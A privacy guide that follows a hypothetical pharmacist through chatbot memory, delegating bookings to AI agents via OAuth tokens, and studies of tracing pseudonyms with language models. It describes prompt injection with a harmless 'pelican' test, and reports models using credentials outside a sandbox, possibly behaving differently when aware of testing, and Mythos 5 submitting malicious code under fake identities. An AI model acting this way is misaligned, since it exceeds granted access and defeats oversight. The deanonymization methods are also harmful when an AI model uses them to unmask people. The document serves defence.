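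Stolen chatbot logins expose more than most, since a shop account shows orders and an address while a chatbot account can hold months of questions about a divorce. The security firm Group-IB reported in June 2023 that logs traded by criminals contained saved ChatGPT logins from 101,134 infected devices. Malware on the device takes every login the browser has saved, so separate browser profiles on the same laptop don't help.

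Some services forbid extra accounts or treat them as a sign of fraud. Facebook's terms allow one personal account. Reddit permits several but punishes people who use them to vote for themselves or evade a ban. OpenAI allows more than two ChatGPT accounts, according to its *Using multiple ChatGPT accounts on web and mobile*. Fraud filters check for new mailboxes, prepaid numbers, VPN addresses and several accounts on one device, and the accounts of someone careful about privacy show most of these signs. Hanna can lower the risk by reading each service's rules and never letting two of her accounts reply to or vote for each other. If a filter flags one anyway, the service may ask for ID, which would undo the separation.

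### Assistants that remember

Hanna can manage most channels when she opens an account, but an AI assistant's memory grows each time she uses it. This memory is information the service saves from earlier conversations and gives to the model in later ones. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the possible sources as past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. If Hanna connected her family mailbox to the Robin Vale account to find one letter from her lawyer, that account would have access to her legal name, her relatives' names and her bank's messages. Disconnecting the mailbox stops further access but does not delete the conversations that already used it.

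Claude has one memory across ordinary chat and Cowork, which carries out longer tasks. This memory is on by default for personal plans. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user chooses to allow it. It never saves government ID numbers, criminal history or immigration status. Claude wouldn't save Hanna's epilepsy to memory by default, but the conversation stays in her history, and Claude can search past chats when she asks it to.

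To remove a fact from ChatGPT's memory, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from and any file or connected source that repeats it, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats. Telling ChatGPT "Don't mention this again" only reduces later references to the fact. The summary of what ChatGPT remembers may also be incomplete, so a fact missing from it may still be stored.

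| Control | What it separates | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Two ChatGPT accounts | Chats, files, memory, settings and billing | OpenAI may enforce its rules across accounts joined in its account switcher |
| ChatGPT project with project-only memory | Chats inside the project from those outside, in both directions | One login, and one name on the account |
| Claude project | Memory and chat search | One login, and one name on the account |
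| ChatGPT temporary chat | New memories, since it creates none | It can use old memories unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before starting |
| Claude incognito chat | Old and new memories | Anthropic keeps the chat for 30 days by default |

TechRadar's *ChatGPT Project-only memory is live* explains that the project-only memory setting is under "More options" when a user creates a project. Projects are enough for topics that would only be awkward to mix. For topics that must stay separate, Hanna needs separate accounts, because a thief or a husband who opens one account can see all its projects. She should also sign in to each account in its own browser profile instead of using the account switcher, which shows OpenAI that the same person uses both.

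### Personal accounts at work

Many people mix their identities by using a personal chatbot account for their job. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that 67% of users access AI services through non-corporate accounts on work devices, and that 45% of employees now regularly use AI on those devices. The employer loses control of its documents, and the chatbot memory in the employee's personal account fills up with work.

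An employer can sometimes take over an employee's private account. A company that has proved it owns an internet domain can claim accounts opened with email addresses at that domain. According to Anthropic's *Move your personal Claude account to a Team or Enterprise organization*, when a company on the Enterprise plan does this, the user gets at least 30 days' notice and chooses whether to move her data into the company's workspace or start afresh. If she moves it, her chats, projects, files and memory all move, and nobody can move them back. Organizations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law can't receive data from personal accounts this way, so a hospital might not be able to offer that option.

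When a ChatGPT user merges a personal workspace into a Business one, her conversations and memories move with it, which OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)* says can't be undone. Business administrators can't require the merge, but some Enterprise organizations may. Administrators of a managed account may be able to read, export and delete its prompts, files and replies, according to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*. Washington University in St. Louis tells its staff and students that a personal account needs a different email address, and that it will delete their migrated history if it deactivates their accounts, for instance when they leave.

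Robin Vale is safe from this because Hanna made a separate address for her. A colleague who signed up years ago with a hospital address and has been asking about a drinking problem ever since should export that history and delete the account before the hospital claims it.

### Details that surface in the wrong place

An assistant's memory can also expose a person who keeps everything in one account, even when no thief is involved. If Hanna asks an assistant to write to her manager requesting Thursday off, and it remembers that she has a custody hearing that day, it may mention the hearing in the message. Researchers have tested how often this happens.

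*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models using ten invented people with an average of 147 personal details each. The models wrote messages on these people's behalf to landlords, doctors, employers and others, and a detail counted as leaked if it appeared even once where it didn't belong. With five attempts at each message, the share of leaked details ranged from 15% for GPT-4o to 69% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o leaked the least, partly because it shared little overall, including only 44% of the details the messages needed.

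Leaks accumulate with use. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of details after one task and 9.6% after 40, and repeating each request five times raised this to 25.1%. Telling the models to respect privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share everything or nothing.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on replies to the user herself, where an irrelevant memory is an intrusion but not a disclosure to someone else. The median model let an unrelated memory distort its reply in 53% of cases, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen3 model. The researchers had searched for cases likely to cause failures, and counted a case as failed if any of three replies failed, so the figures are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often this happens in daily use. Newer models have since replaced most of those in both tests. The gap between the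 best and the worst suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem.

Filtering memories before the model sees them reduces these intrusions, but it also makes models fail to use relevant memories more often. A strict filter based on similarity to the question cut intrusions from 50% to none, but raised failures to use relevant memories from 20% to 97% of the cases that needed them. Filtering with a second model cut intrusions only to 31% and raised those failures from 19% to 27%.

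Removing sensitive facts isn't enough either, because harmless facts can combine to reveal a secret. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, describe a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another, and later finds a directory showing that the code stands for a counseling program. They built 288 cases in which no single session revealed the secret, then gave the assistant an ordinary task that didn't require it. Despite instructions not to volunteer private facts, a small open model stated the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases with six different memory systems, and in 22.9% when it could read the whole history. A filter that checks memories one at a time for sensitive topics could miss such combinations. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, showed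 that an observer can sometimes infer remembered facts even from replies that never state them.

Anyone can test whether their accounts are kept separate. Hanna could falsely tell the Robin Vale account that she is allergic to papaya, then ask her other accounts and projects for fruit salad recipes. One recipe without a papaya warning proves little. If a leak would show in one reply out of ten, ten separate requests would catch it about 65% of the time, and thirty would catch it about 96%.

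## Letting an AI agent act under a person's identity

An assistant that remembers too much can put a private fact into the wrong message. An AI agent is an assistant that can also log in to services, send mail and spend money, so its mistakes have consequences beyond the conversation. Before Hanna lets one book a flight, she has to choose whether it will use her own login with the airline or its own identity, with limited permission from her.

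### A borrowed login and a delegated permission

The quickest method is for Hanna to give the agent her password, or let it work in a browser where she is already signed in. The airline then sees only Hanna, so it can't set tighter limits for the agent, and it records everything the agent does under her name. The agent can do whatever she can, including changing the email address on the account. To stop it, she has to change the password and sign out every device, including her own.

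An open browser also gives the agent access to every other site where she is signed in. If one of them is the family mailbox, the agent can reset the passwords of her other accounts, just as her husband could from the old laptop.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a less obvious failure. A physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as a physician and opens a record that includes a specialist's video. The agent can only read text, so it writes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had identified the kind of agent logging in, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

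With a delegated permission, the agent has its own identity, and the airline receives a signed statement of what the agent may do for Hanna and until when. South and colleagues want any service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person allowed this particular action. Hanna can cancel the permission without changing her own login.

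Many websites offer no such permission, so the agent has to use Hanna's logged-in session. She can limit the damage it could do by giving it a browser profile that is signed in only to the site it needs.

### Delegation step by step

Most delegation on the internet uses OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where someone can let a calendar app read their airline bookings. OpenID Connect adds a way for a service to learn who the user is, and "Sign in with Google" uses it. South and colleagues extend both standards to AI agents.

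1. Hanna signs in to her login provider and registers the agent there. The provider can then tell other services what the agent is, including its known limitations.
2. She authorizes a task, such as booking one return flight for up to $600.
3. Her software signs a delegation token, a short piece of data that refers to both her identity and the agent's. It lists what the agent may do and when the permission expires.
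4. The agent shows the token to the airline. The airline checks the signatures and the expiry time, and refuses any request outside the token's scope.
5. The airline logs the booking under both names, with the time and the permission that allowed it.
6. The permission ends when it expires or when Hanna withdraws it.

An agent can keep its access after the person withdraws permission, because services often check a token's signature without contacting the provider and so accept the token until it expires. If tokens last an hour, the agent keeps access for half an hour on average. Five-minute tokens cut that to two and a half minutes, but the agent has to fetch twelve an hour, and each fetch shows the provider that the agent is active. A sensible compromise is for the service to check with the provider before each payment and rely on the signature for everything else.

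### What OAuth lacks for agents

Token exchange, an extension that internet engineers standardized in 2020, lets software trade one token for another with a narrower scope or a different destination. The new token can name Hanna alone, which hides the agent from the airline much as a borrowed login does, or it can name Hanna as the "subject" and the agent as the "actor". If the agent passes the job to a second agent, the token can list both, so anyone who reads it later can follow the chain. But under the standard, services must consider only the subject and the current actor when they decide on access, so an airline that follows it can't refuse a request because of an agent earlier in the chain.

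OAuth's permissions are usually short labels that each service defines, such as "read mail" or "create bookings". These are enough for a calendar app, which does the same few things every day. But an agent decides what to do as it goes along, and "create bookings" covers both a $200 flight to a conference and a $9,000 flight to Tahiti. A later extension lets a permission specify an amount or a payee, but each service has to build support for it. The labels also don't limit what the access is used for, so an agent allowed to search a mailbox for a booking number can also read emails from the user's lawyer.

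Hanna would probably rather set limits in her own words. South and colleagues think plain language is too ambiguous for software to enforce, since "private emails" can mean different things in different settings. They suggest that a model turn her sentence into precise rules about which folders, accounts and sites the agent may use. She would review the rules and ordinary software would enforce them, so the limits would hold even if someone tricked the agent. The weak point is the review, because she may miss a mistake in a long list of rules.

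Asking her to confirm every step doesn't solve this either. People who get too many requests start approving them without reading them, which security researchers call prompt fatigue. Confirmation works better if the agent asks for it only before payments, messages to new people and transfers of information between accounts.

### One agent with several identities

All these checks apply to one account at a time, so an agent that holds several accounts can cause harm even when its permission is valid at every service involved.

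The simplest mistake is acting under the wrong account. An agent with access to Hanna's work and family mailboxes may write to her manager from the family address, or charge a holiday to the hospital's card because it was on file. The first sign is usually a confirmation in the wrong mailbox or an unexpected charge on a statement. Designers can reduce these errors by removing the default account, so the agent must name one for each action, and by showing the account's name in every confirmation.

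The agent can also carry information between accounts. OAuth lets it read the private calendar and write to the work calendar, and neither service can detect when it copies a line from the first into the second. Five accounts create 20 such routes, because information from each can leak into the other four.

Text that the agent reads can also mislead it. A language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of a web page in the same form, so it may treat a sentence in a hotel's email as a request from Hanna. Attackers write such sentences deliberately, which is called prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison warned in 2025 about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and a way to send information out. Hanna might grant each of these through a different account and think each one harmless, but a single agent with access to all the accounts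 has all three. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents attackers from stealing her data this way.

Hanna can try a harmless version herself. She emails herself a message asking any assistant that reads it to end its reply with the word "pelican", then asks the agent to summarize her mail. If the word appears, a stranger's instructions could work too. If it doesn't, a less crude attempt might still work.

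### How often agents use credentials they were not given

Limits on a token don't help if the agent finds another credential and uses that. Anthropic tests for this by running the model in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. It weakens the sandbox on purpose to see whether the model will exploit the gap. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

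That is a large improvement, but 3.1% is not negligible for an agent that works all day. If each scenario carried an independent 3.1% chance of crossing the boundary, an agent that met 20 of them would cross it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.969²⁰, or 47%. The rate in daily use is probably lower, because ordinary errands present fewer opportunities to cross the boundary than a test designed to create them.

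The 3.1% figure could also be too low, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a separate set of automated audits in which awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic didn't report whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse. If it made the model more careful in the sandbox too, the 3.1% would understate the risk.

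Mythos 5 has also caused harm outside a sandbox. During a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, it created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*. In a test described by InfoQ (2026), 15 outside systems ran code the model had published, and the model used credentials taken from one of them to enter a security company's network.

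Nobody had delegated these identities to the model, so carefully limiting the scope of its own token would have made no difference. The services that receive the credentials have to provide the defense. A stolen token is much less useful if it works only with a cryptographic key held in its owner's hardware, and a token that expires in minutes gives a thief little time to use it.

### A trip booked from two accounts

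The hospital sends Hanna to a conference in Chicago on a Wednesday and Thursday. It will pay for a return flight and for Tuesday and Wednesday nights. She wants to stay until Saturday at her own expense, because she has an appointment with an epilepsy specialist on Friday.

Suppose Hanna connects one agent to both calendars, both mailboxes and both cards, and tells it to book the trip. It finds the appointment and books four nights near the clinic on the hospital's card. The hospital's travel site asks for a reason for the extra nights, and the agent enters "appointment at epilepsy clinic". Without exceeding its permissions, the agent has revealed to her employer what she has hidden for years.

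South and colleagues recommend separate credentials for an assistant's work and personal roles. Hanna can go further and use two agents that share nothing.

| | Work agent | Personal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Login provider | The hospital's | Hanna's own |
| Can read | Her work calendar for that week | Only the dates she types in |
| Can book | One return flight and two nights | Two nights at one hotel |
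| Spending limit | $900 | $400, and she confirms the payment |
| Card | Stored in the hospital's travel site | Stored with the hotel |
| Permission ends | After the booking, or on Friday | After the booking, or in 24 hours |
| Who can read the log | The hospital | Hanna |

She tells the work agent to book the return flight for Saturday and gives "personal days" as the reason. The hospital learns that she is staying on, but not why.

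The personal agent finds a room at $180 a night, $360 in all. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), an approval in Google's Agent Payments Protocol is a signed "mandate" that includes a hash of the transaction's contents, so Hanna's approval can't be used to pay for a different room. A receipt comes back afterwards.

Hanna's $400 spending limit can fail if the hotel's site is slow and the agent sends its $360 request twice. Both requests may pass the check because the full $400 is still unspent, and Hanna pays $720. Under the scheme in *Provable Authority*, the system first sets the money aside and then issues a credential that works only once. The second request would fail because only $40 would be left.

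If the hotel's page contains text telling AI assistants to forward the guest's documents, the personal agent can't comply because it has no mailbox or documents to send. However, Hanna has to set up two agents and carry the dates between them, and neither will warn her if the two hotels are an hour apart. She should also keep Robin Vale and quietheron away from both agents, since the work agent needs her legal name and birth date for the flight.

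### Proposals for agent identity

Hanna can arrange most of this today only where the services cooperate, and several groups are trying to make that more common. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information about the system, as they could look up a particular Boeing 747 and its model. They thought identifiers were most justified where a system makes payments or contacts real people. The hotel could use an identifier to learn what it is dealing with, but not what Hanna has allowed. The delegation token adds that information, and South and colleagues built their design partly on Chan's proposal.

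The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, addresses AI agents in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, edited by South (2025). The paper recommends OAuth 2.0 and the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools. It also advises organizations to manage agents as they manage staff accounts, with clear rules from creation to removal, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*. This would catch an agent that still has access to the payroll site a year after its project ended. The paper also discusses harder problems, including permissions that pass from agent to agent.

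NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on how organizations should identify and control agents that use their systems. It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*), and NIST is still collecting comments. The project is for businesses, so the hospital is likely to benefit from it before Hanna does.

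These proposals mostly fit together. For somebody choosing an agent now, OAuth permissions and separate accounts matter most, because they already work.

### Accountability and the agent's log

In a dispute, a log lets Hanna show that she approved only one room, and lets the hotel show that she approved that one. Under the law of agency, a person can be bound by what an outsider reasonably believed her representative was allowed to do, even if she never allowed it. It's uncertain how far courts will apply this to AI agents. In a case that South and colleagues discuss, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. That chatbot belonged to the company, but a hotel could similarly argue that Hanna is bound by what her agent did. Her best answer would be a token with a $400 limit, since a hotel that read the limit and charged $720 couldn't reasonably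 have believed she had agreed.

The same records also reveal details of her life. Under OpenID Connect, the login provider takes part each time an agent gains access to a service, so South and colleagues warn that it could track the agent across services. A provider that saw the agent log in to an airline, a hotel and a clinic's booking page within an hour would know about the trip and could guess that she was ill. An agent also does errands that a person would otherwise do by phone or in a shop, so its log may cover more of her life than her own logins do.

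One remedy is for the provider to give Hanna a different identifier at each service, much like the per-service tags, though the provider itself could still match them. If services check signed credentials themselves, as with the EU's age app, the provider isn't told about each use, but the credentials are harder to withdraw. The agent's own identifier would also link everything the agent does if it never changed. Using a new identifier for each session, as Chan and colleagues describe, avoids this if only the agent's operator can connect the session to Hanna and does so only in a dispute.

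The log can also hold less. For a payment, the service needs the time, the amount and the permission that allowed it. It can store the other details as a salted digest while Hanna keeps the originals, which she can produce if the charge is contested. The service doesn't need the pages the agent read or the model's reasoning, which are more revealing and rarely settle who authorized what. Investigators of a break-in may want them, so a company that keeps them should store them separately and delete them sooner.

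An agent can do much of its work without using anyone's identity. It can compare flights and hotels without signing in. If Hanna lets it act under her identity only when she is ready to book, the log will contain one purchase and none of the searches that led to it.

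## Measuring whether a pseudonym can be traced

Even if Hanna keeps her agents, mailboxes and browsers apart, quietheron's posts stay public, and anyone can compare them with web pages about her that use her own name. Researchers can measure how well this works by taking accounts whose owners they know, hiding the connection, and counting how often an attacker recovers it.

Recall and precision measure an attack's success. Recall is the share of people with a match whom the attacker correctly finds, and precision is the share of the attacker's claims that are correct. An attacker can usually raise precision by abstaining (naming nobody) in doubtful cases, but this lowers recall, so neither number means much without the other.

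### Matching film ratings

In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It had removed the names and told subscribers that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records.

In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) tested how much an attacker would have to know about a Netflix subscriber to find her record.

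1. The attacker lists a few films that she has rated, with rough ratings and dates.
2. A program scores every record by how well it fits the list. Each film has a weight of 1/log(number of subscribers who rated it), so a film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
3. The program compares the best score with the second best. It claims a match only if the gap is at least 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, and otherwise abstains.

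Eight film ratings singled out 99% of the records, even when two were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. Few of the half-million subscribers had a record close to anyone else's, because almost everyone had rated some films that few others had.

Netflix had published records for only about an eighth of its subscribers, so an attacker's target might not be in the data. To test whether their program could detect a missing target, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the program again. It usually reported, correctly, that there was no match.

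In those trials, the attacker's knowledge came from the Netflix records themselves. For a more realistic test, the researchers took the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, an online film database, and found two of those users in the Netflix data. The best-matching records for these two scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runners-up, while the gap for nearly all the other users was no more than 2. One of the two records suggested its owner's politics and religion, which his public ratings did not. Narayanan and Shmatikov called this a proof of concept because the sample was too small to show what share of IMDb users an attacker could find.

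The method depends on structured data, with the same films, stars and dates on both sides. Quietheron's posts have no such columns.

### Four stages for ordinary text

Lermen and colleagues kept the outline of the Netflix attack and used language models to make it work on ordinary writing.

1. Extract: a model reads everything an account has posted and summarizes what it reveals about the writer, such as a city, a job, hobbies, opinions and things mentioned in passing.
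2. Search: software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. It then retrieves the candidates closest to the account.
3. Reason: a more capable model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate, or none.
4. Calibrate: a model gives each proposed match a confidence score, or ranks the matches by comparing them in pairs. The attacker keeps only those above a chosen threshold.

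For quietheron, the first stage would probably produce "pharmacist, woman, small town, epilepsy" and a birthday. The second would retrieve professional profiles of pharmacists in small towns, and the third would look for the one that fits.

The later stages are necessary because similar summaries often belong to different people. In one test on Reddit accounts, the search ranked the right candidate first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time. The similarity score was also a poor indicator of whether a match was correct.

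### Building tests with known answers

Researchers who try to trace accounts whose owners are really hidden can't check their answers without exposing someone. Lermen and colleagues therefore built three sets of accounts for which they already knew the answers.

- LinkedIn and Hacker News: 987 people had linked their LinkedIn profile, a public résumé, from their account on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The researchers removed names, links and handles from the Hacker News side. The attack had to find each person's account among about 89,000.
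- Reddit film forums: 9,781 people had posted both in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. The researchers treated each person's two sets of posts as separate accounts and kept only the opinions about films.
- Reddit before and after: the researchers split users' comments into an earlier and a later part and discarded a year in between. The attack had to match 5,000 earlier parts with 10,000 later ones, half of which belonged to other people.

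| Test | Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | Netflix method, adapted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| | All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Reddit before and after | Netflix method, adapted | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| | Extract and search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| | All four stages | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| Reddit film forums | All four stages | 8.5% | 2.8% |

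The older method scores near zero here partly because the researchers had to give it substitutes for ratings, such as a person's employer, city and programming languages, or the forums where they post. These scores don't contradict its success on Netflix's data.

The film test shows most clearly that people are easier to trace when they discuss more of the same things in both places. At 90% precision, the attack found 3.1% of the people who had discussed only one film in both places, 8.4% of those with two to four films in common, 23.2% with five to nine, and 48.1% with ten or more. The overall figure is low because nearly half the people had only one film in common. Hanna's risk likewise depends more on how much of quietheron's writing also appears under her own name than on how much quietheron writes.

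### An agent with a search engine

The tests so far gave the attacker a fixed list of candidates. Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent only a description of a person, with the direct identifiers removed, and let it search the web. It correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, a precision of 90%. In almost all other cases it gave no name. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or at most about $6 per correct name.

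The agent did less well on Reddit. It named 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong answers, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with one wrong answer. The career posts were mostly general talk about software jobs and mentioned few employers or projects the agent could search for.

### When most people have no match

In all these tests, everyone the attacker looked for was there to be found. Outside a test, most people on a list have no hidden account on any given forum, and each of them is a chance to name someone wrongly. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

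Precision(*p*) = *p*·TPR / (*p*·TPR + *p*·FMR + (1 − *p*)·FPIR)

Here *p* is the share of the people searched for who have a match. TPR, the true positive rate, is the same as recall. FMR, the false match rate, is the share of people with a match for whom the attacker names the wrong one. FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of people without a match for whom the attacker names one.

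Suppose TPR is 0.45, FMR is 0.01 and FPIR is 0.005. An attacker who looks for 100,000 people then gets these results.

| Share with a match (*p*) | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 4,500 | 550 | 89% |
| 0.01 | 450 | 505 | 47% |
| 0.001 | 45 | about 500 | 8% |

The attack is equally good in every row, but wrong names come to far outnumber correct ones as matches become rare, just as adults made up most of the accounts the age predictor flagged when few users were minors.

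A careful attacker therefore abstains more often when matches are rare. To keep 90% precision at *p* = 0.001 with the same recall, he could name someone for only about one in 25,000 people without a match, instead of one in 200. In practice, a threshold that strict also discards many correct matches, so he finds fewer people.

Prior knowledge has the opposite effect. If Hanna's husband knows that she posts on the epilepsy forum under some name, *p* is 1 for his search, and an attack that would be nearly useless for searching through strangers could work well for him.

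Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their attack would still find 9% of those people at 90% precision. But they tested it on only 5,000 people without a match. Their estimated recall levels off at 9% instead of falling toward zero as matches become rarer, which suggests that the attack named nobody for these 5,000 people at the strictest threshold. Zero errors in 5,000 trials are still compatible with a true error rate as high as 0.06%, which would mean a precision of about 1.5% if one person in 10,000 had a match. The estimate may be right, but confirming it would take a test with millions of people who have no match.

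### What a wrong name does

Suppose Hanna's hospital has 2,000 employees, two of whom post on the epilepsy forum, and a manager runs all 2,000 names through an attack with the illustrative rates above. He can expect to find one of the two. He can also expect to match ten other employees to strangers' accounts, and so to believe they have epilepsy because of what someone else posted.

A person wrongly identified as quietheron may never find out. If she does, she will have trouble clearing herself, because the best proof would be to show who quietheron is. Years of a stranger's posts become part of her reputation, and they may contain worse things than an illness, such as an admission of drug use or an attack on the employer. If Hanna learned of the mistake, she could correct it only by revealing that she wrote the posts.

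Language models make such errors more persuasive by giving reasons for them. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) found that when the right person had appeared in a model's search results but the model gave a different answer, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. Users should treat a name from such a tool as a lead to check, and evaluators should report wrong names separately from abstentions.

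### What the tests leave out

The people in the LinkedIn test had publicly linked their accounts, so they presumably weren't trying to hide. Removing the links afterwards doesn't make their posts resemble those of someone who was careful from the start. Quietheron would probably be harder to find than the average person in that test, except that she was careless about her birthday.

The split Reddit accounts have a different bias, because both parts come from one person using one account, with the same habits and often the same forums. A person who opens a second account to discuss an illness may write about nothing else there. The researchers also chose people who write much more than most for the before-and-after test, with at least 200 comments over three years or more and at least 100 on each side of the gap.

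Lermen and colleagues accept that these biases may inflate recall, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still apply to ordinary accounts, since a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about them. The Reddit agent trials give that argument mixed support. Precision held at 90% for the people seeking career advice but was only 72% for the academics, and both groups were too small to settle the question.

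The figures for large populations are extrapolations. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. A straight line fitted to the measurements falls about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold, and reaches 45% at a million candidates. The same method gives about 35% for the split Reddit accounts, but the largest pool tested there had 10,000 accounts, and the researchers call that estimate coarse. Recall could fall faster as the pool approaches a million, because each person is more likely to have someone very similar in it.

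The models' training data probably also included Reddit and Hacker News, so the models may have recalled some people's identities instead of inferring them. Longer reasoning improved the results, which suggests that recall doesn't fully explain them.

These tests can also underestimate how easily a pseudonym can be traced. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and an attacker could use information the researchers left out, such as writing style or posting times.

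### People who really were pseudonymous

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, avoided relying on volunteers by studying 250 active Reddit users who had not identified themselves. Their system, AutoProfiler, uses four separate agents to plan, collect posts, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. It found an average of 86 details per user. For example, it drew a clue to one user's height from a remark about fitting into a small sports car.

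Fewer than 5% of the users had revealed an explicit identifier. The researchers took the ten who looked most identifiable and entered their details into LinkedIn's search filters by hand, which left fewer than five profiles for each. For one user, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender left a single profile, which also matched on age and language. This is weaker evidence than a correct match in Lermen's tests because nobody could confirm the identity, and results for ten hand-picked users are little evidence about the other 240.

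Du and colleagues also found that users who disclosed the most sensitive things tended to reveal the least about who they were. Many people evidently balance the two already. Hanna is an exception. As quietheron, she has discussed her illness and also given her job, town and birthday.

### The interviewed scientists

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its software had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, after removing names and some other details. The 125 scientists interviewed had described their research projects, and a reader can use such a description to find a published paper with its authors' names on it.

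Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 scientists who had discussed published work in interviews and found the publications of six. Some were dissertations, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. The model reported very high confidence in seven cases, but Li rejected one after reading the interview and the papers, because the scientist's main project had probably not been published yet.

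The interviews contained things that people say more freely when they aren't named. Some scientists doubted their own technical skills or criticized colleagues, and some described uses of AI that might break a journal's or an employer's rules. Li reported the findings to Anthropic the day after the release and suggested taking the data down. The company answered that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called its redactions "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the consent terms on the dataset's page and left the interviews online. But Li points out that the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they said would be personally attributed to them.

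Several teams have since repeated the exercise. Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on 33 scientists and judged that it had named nine correctly and two wrongly. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues identified six people, who may or may not be the six Li identified, since neither team published names. Wen and Li ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews, and on the first pass it named 61 people with high confidence. Because a search agent can give a different answer each time, they repeated the search up to four times and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews.

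The choice of denominator explains much of the gap between 27% (9 of 33) and 3.4%. Those nine people are 7% of all the scientists, and most people in the larger group do jobs that leave no published work to find. There were also no confirmed identities to check any of these counts against. Requiring repeated agreement removes random mistakes, but not a mistake that a model makes all four times.

Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from facts about real people who had identified themselves in a Reddit question-and-answer forum, so the correct names were known. The five best of 15 model setups each correctly identified the person behind 47% to 48% of the interviews. For the six strongest setups that could search the web, 18% to 45% of all the names offered were correct, but 89% to 97% of the names offered with high confidence were correct. An attacker can therefore discard most of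 the wrong names without extra work by keeping only the high-confidence ones.

Without web access, three open-weight models named between 15% and 28% of the people, evidently from their training. Taking a page off the web would not remove that knowledge. But the test group included many journalists, filmmakers, company founders and professors, who leave unusually large public records. Even within this group, the setups on average found 51% of the professors with high confidence but only 6% of the actors, who share their credits with large casts. A hospital pharmacist would have a much smaller public record than most of these people.

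### Where the attacks did poorly

The strongest evidence that tracing can fail comes from court decisions. Swiss courts publish rulings without the names of the people involved. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) tested whether language models could identify those people. They worked with the country's Federal Supreme Court, which knew the real names and could check guesses. Across 7,673 rulings, the models identified one person, and two small models trained on legal text made that match. GPT-4, tested on the 50 most promising rulings, declined to guess.

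These models had no access to the web. The researchers also linked seven rulings to newspaper coverage by hand. When software retrieved passages from a collection that included the right articles, GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, although it gave the full name for only one. The researchers concluded that the risk was low for now and warned that it would grow as models gained search tools.

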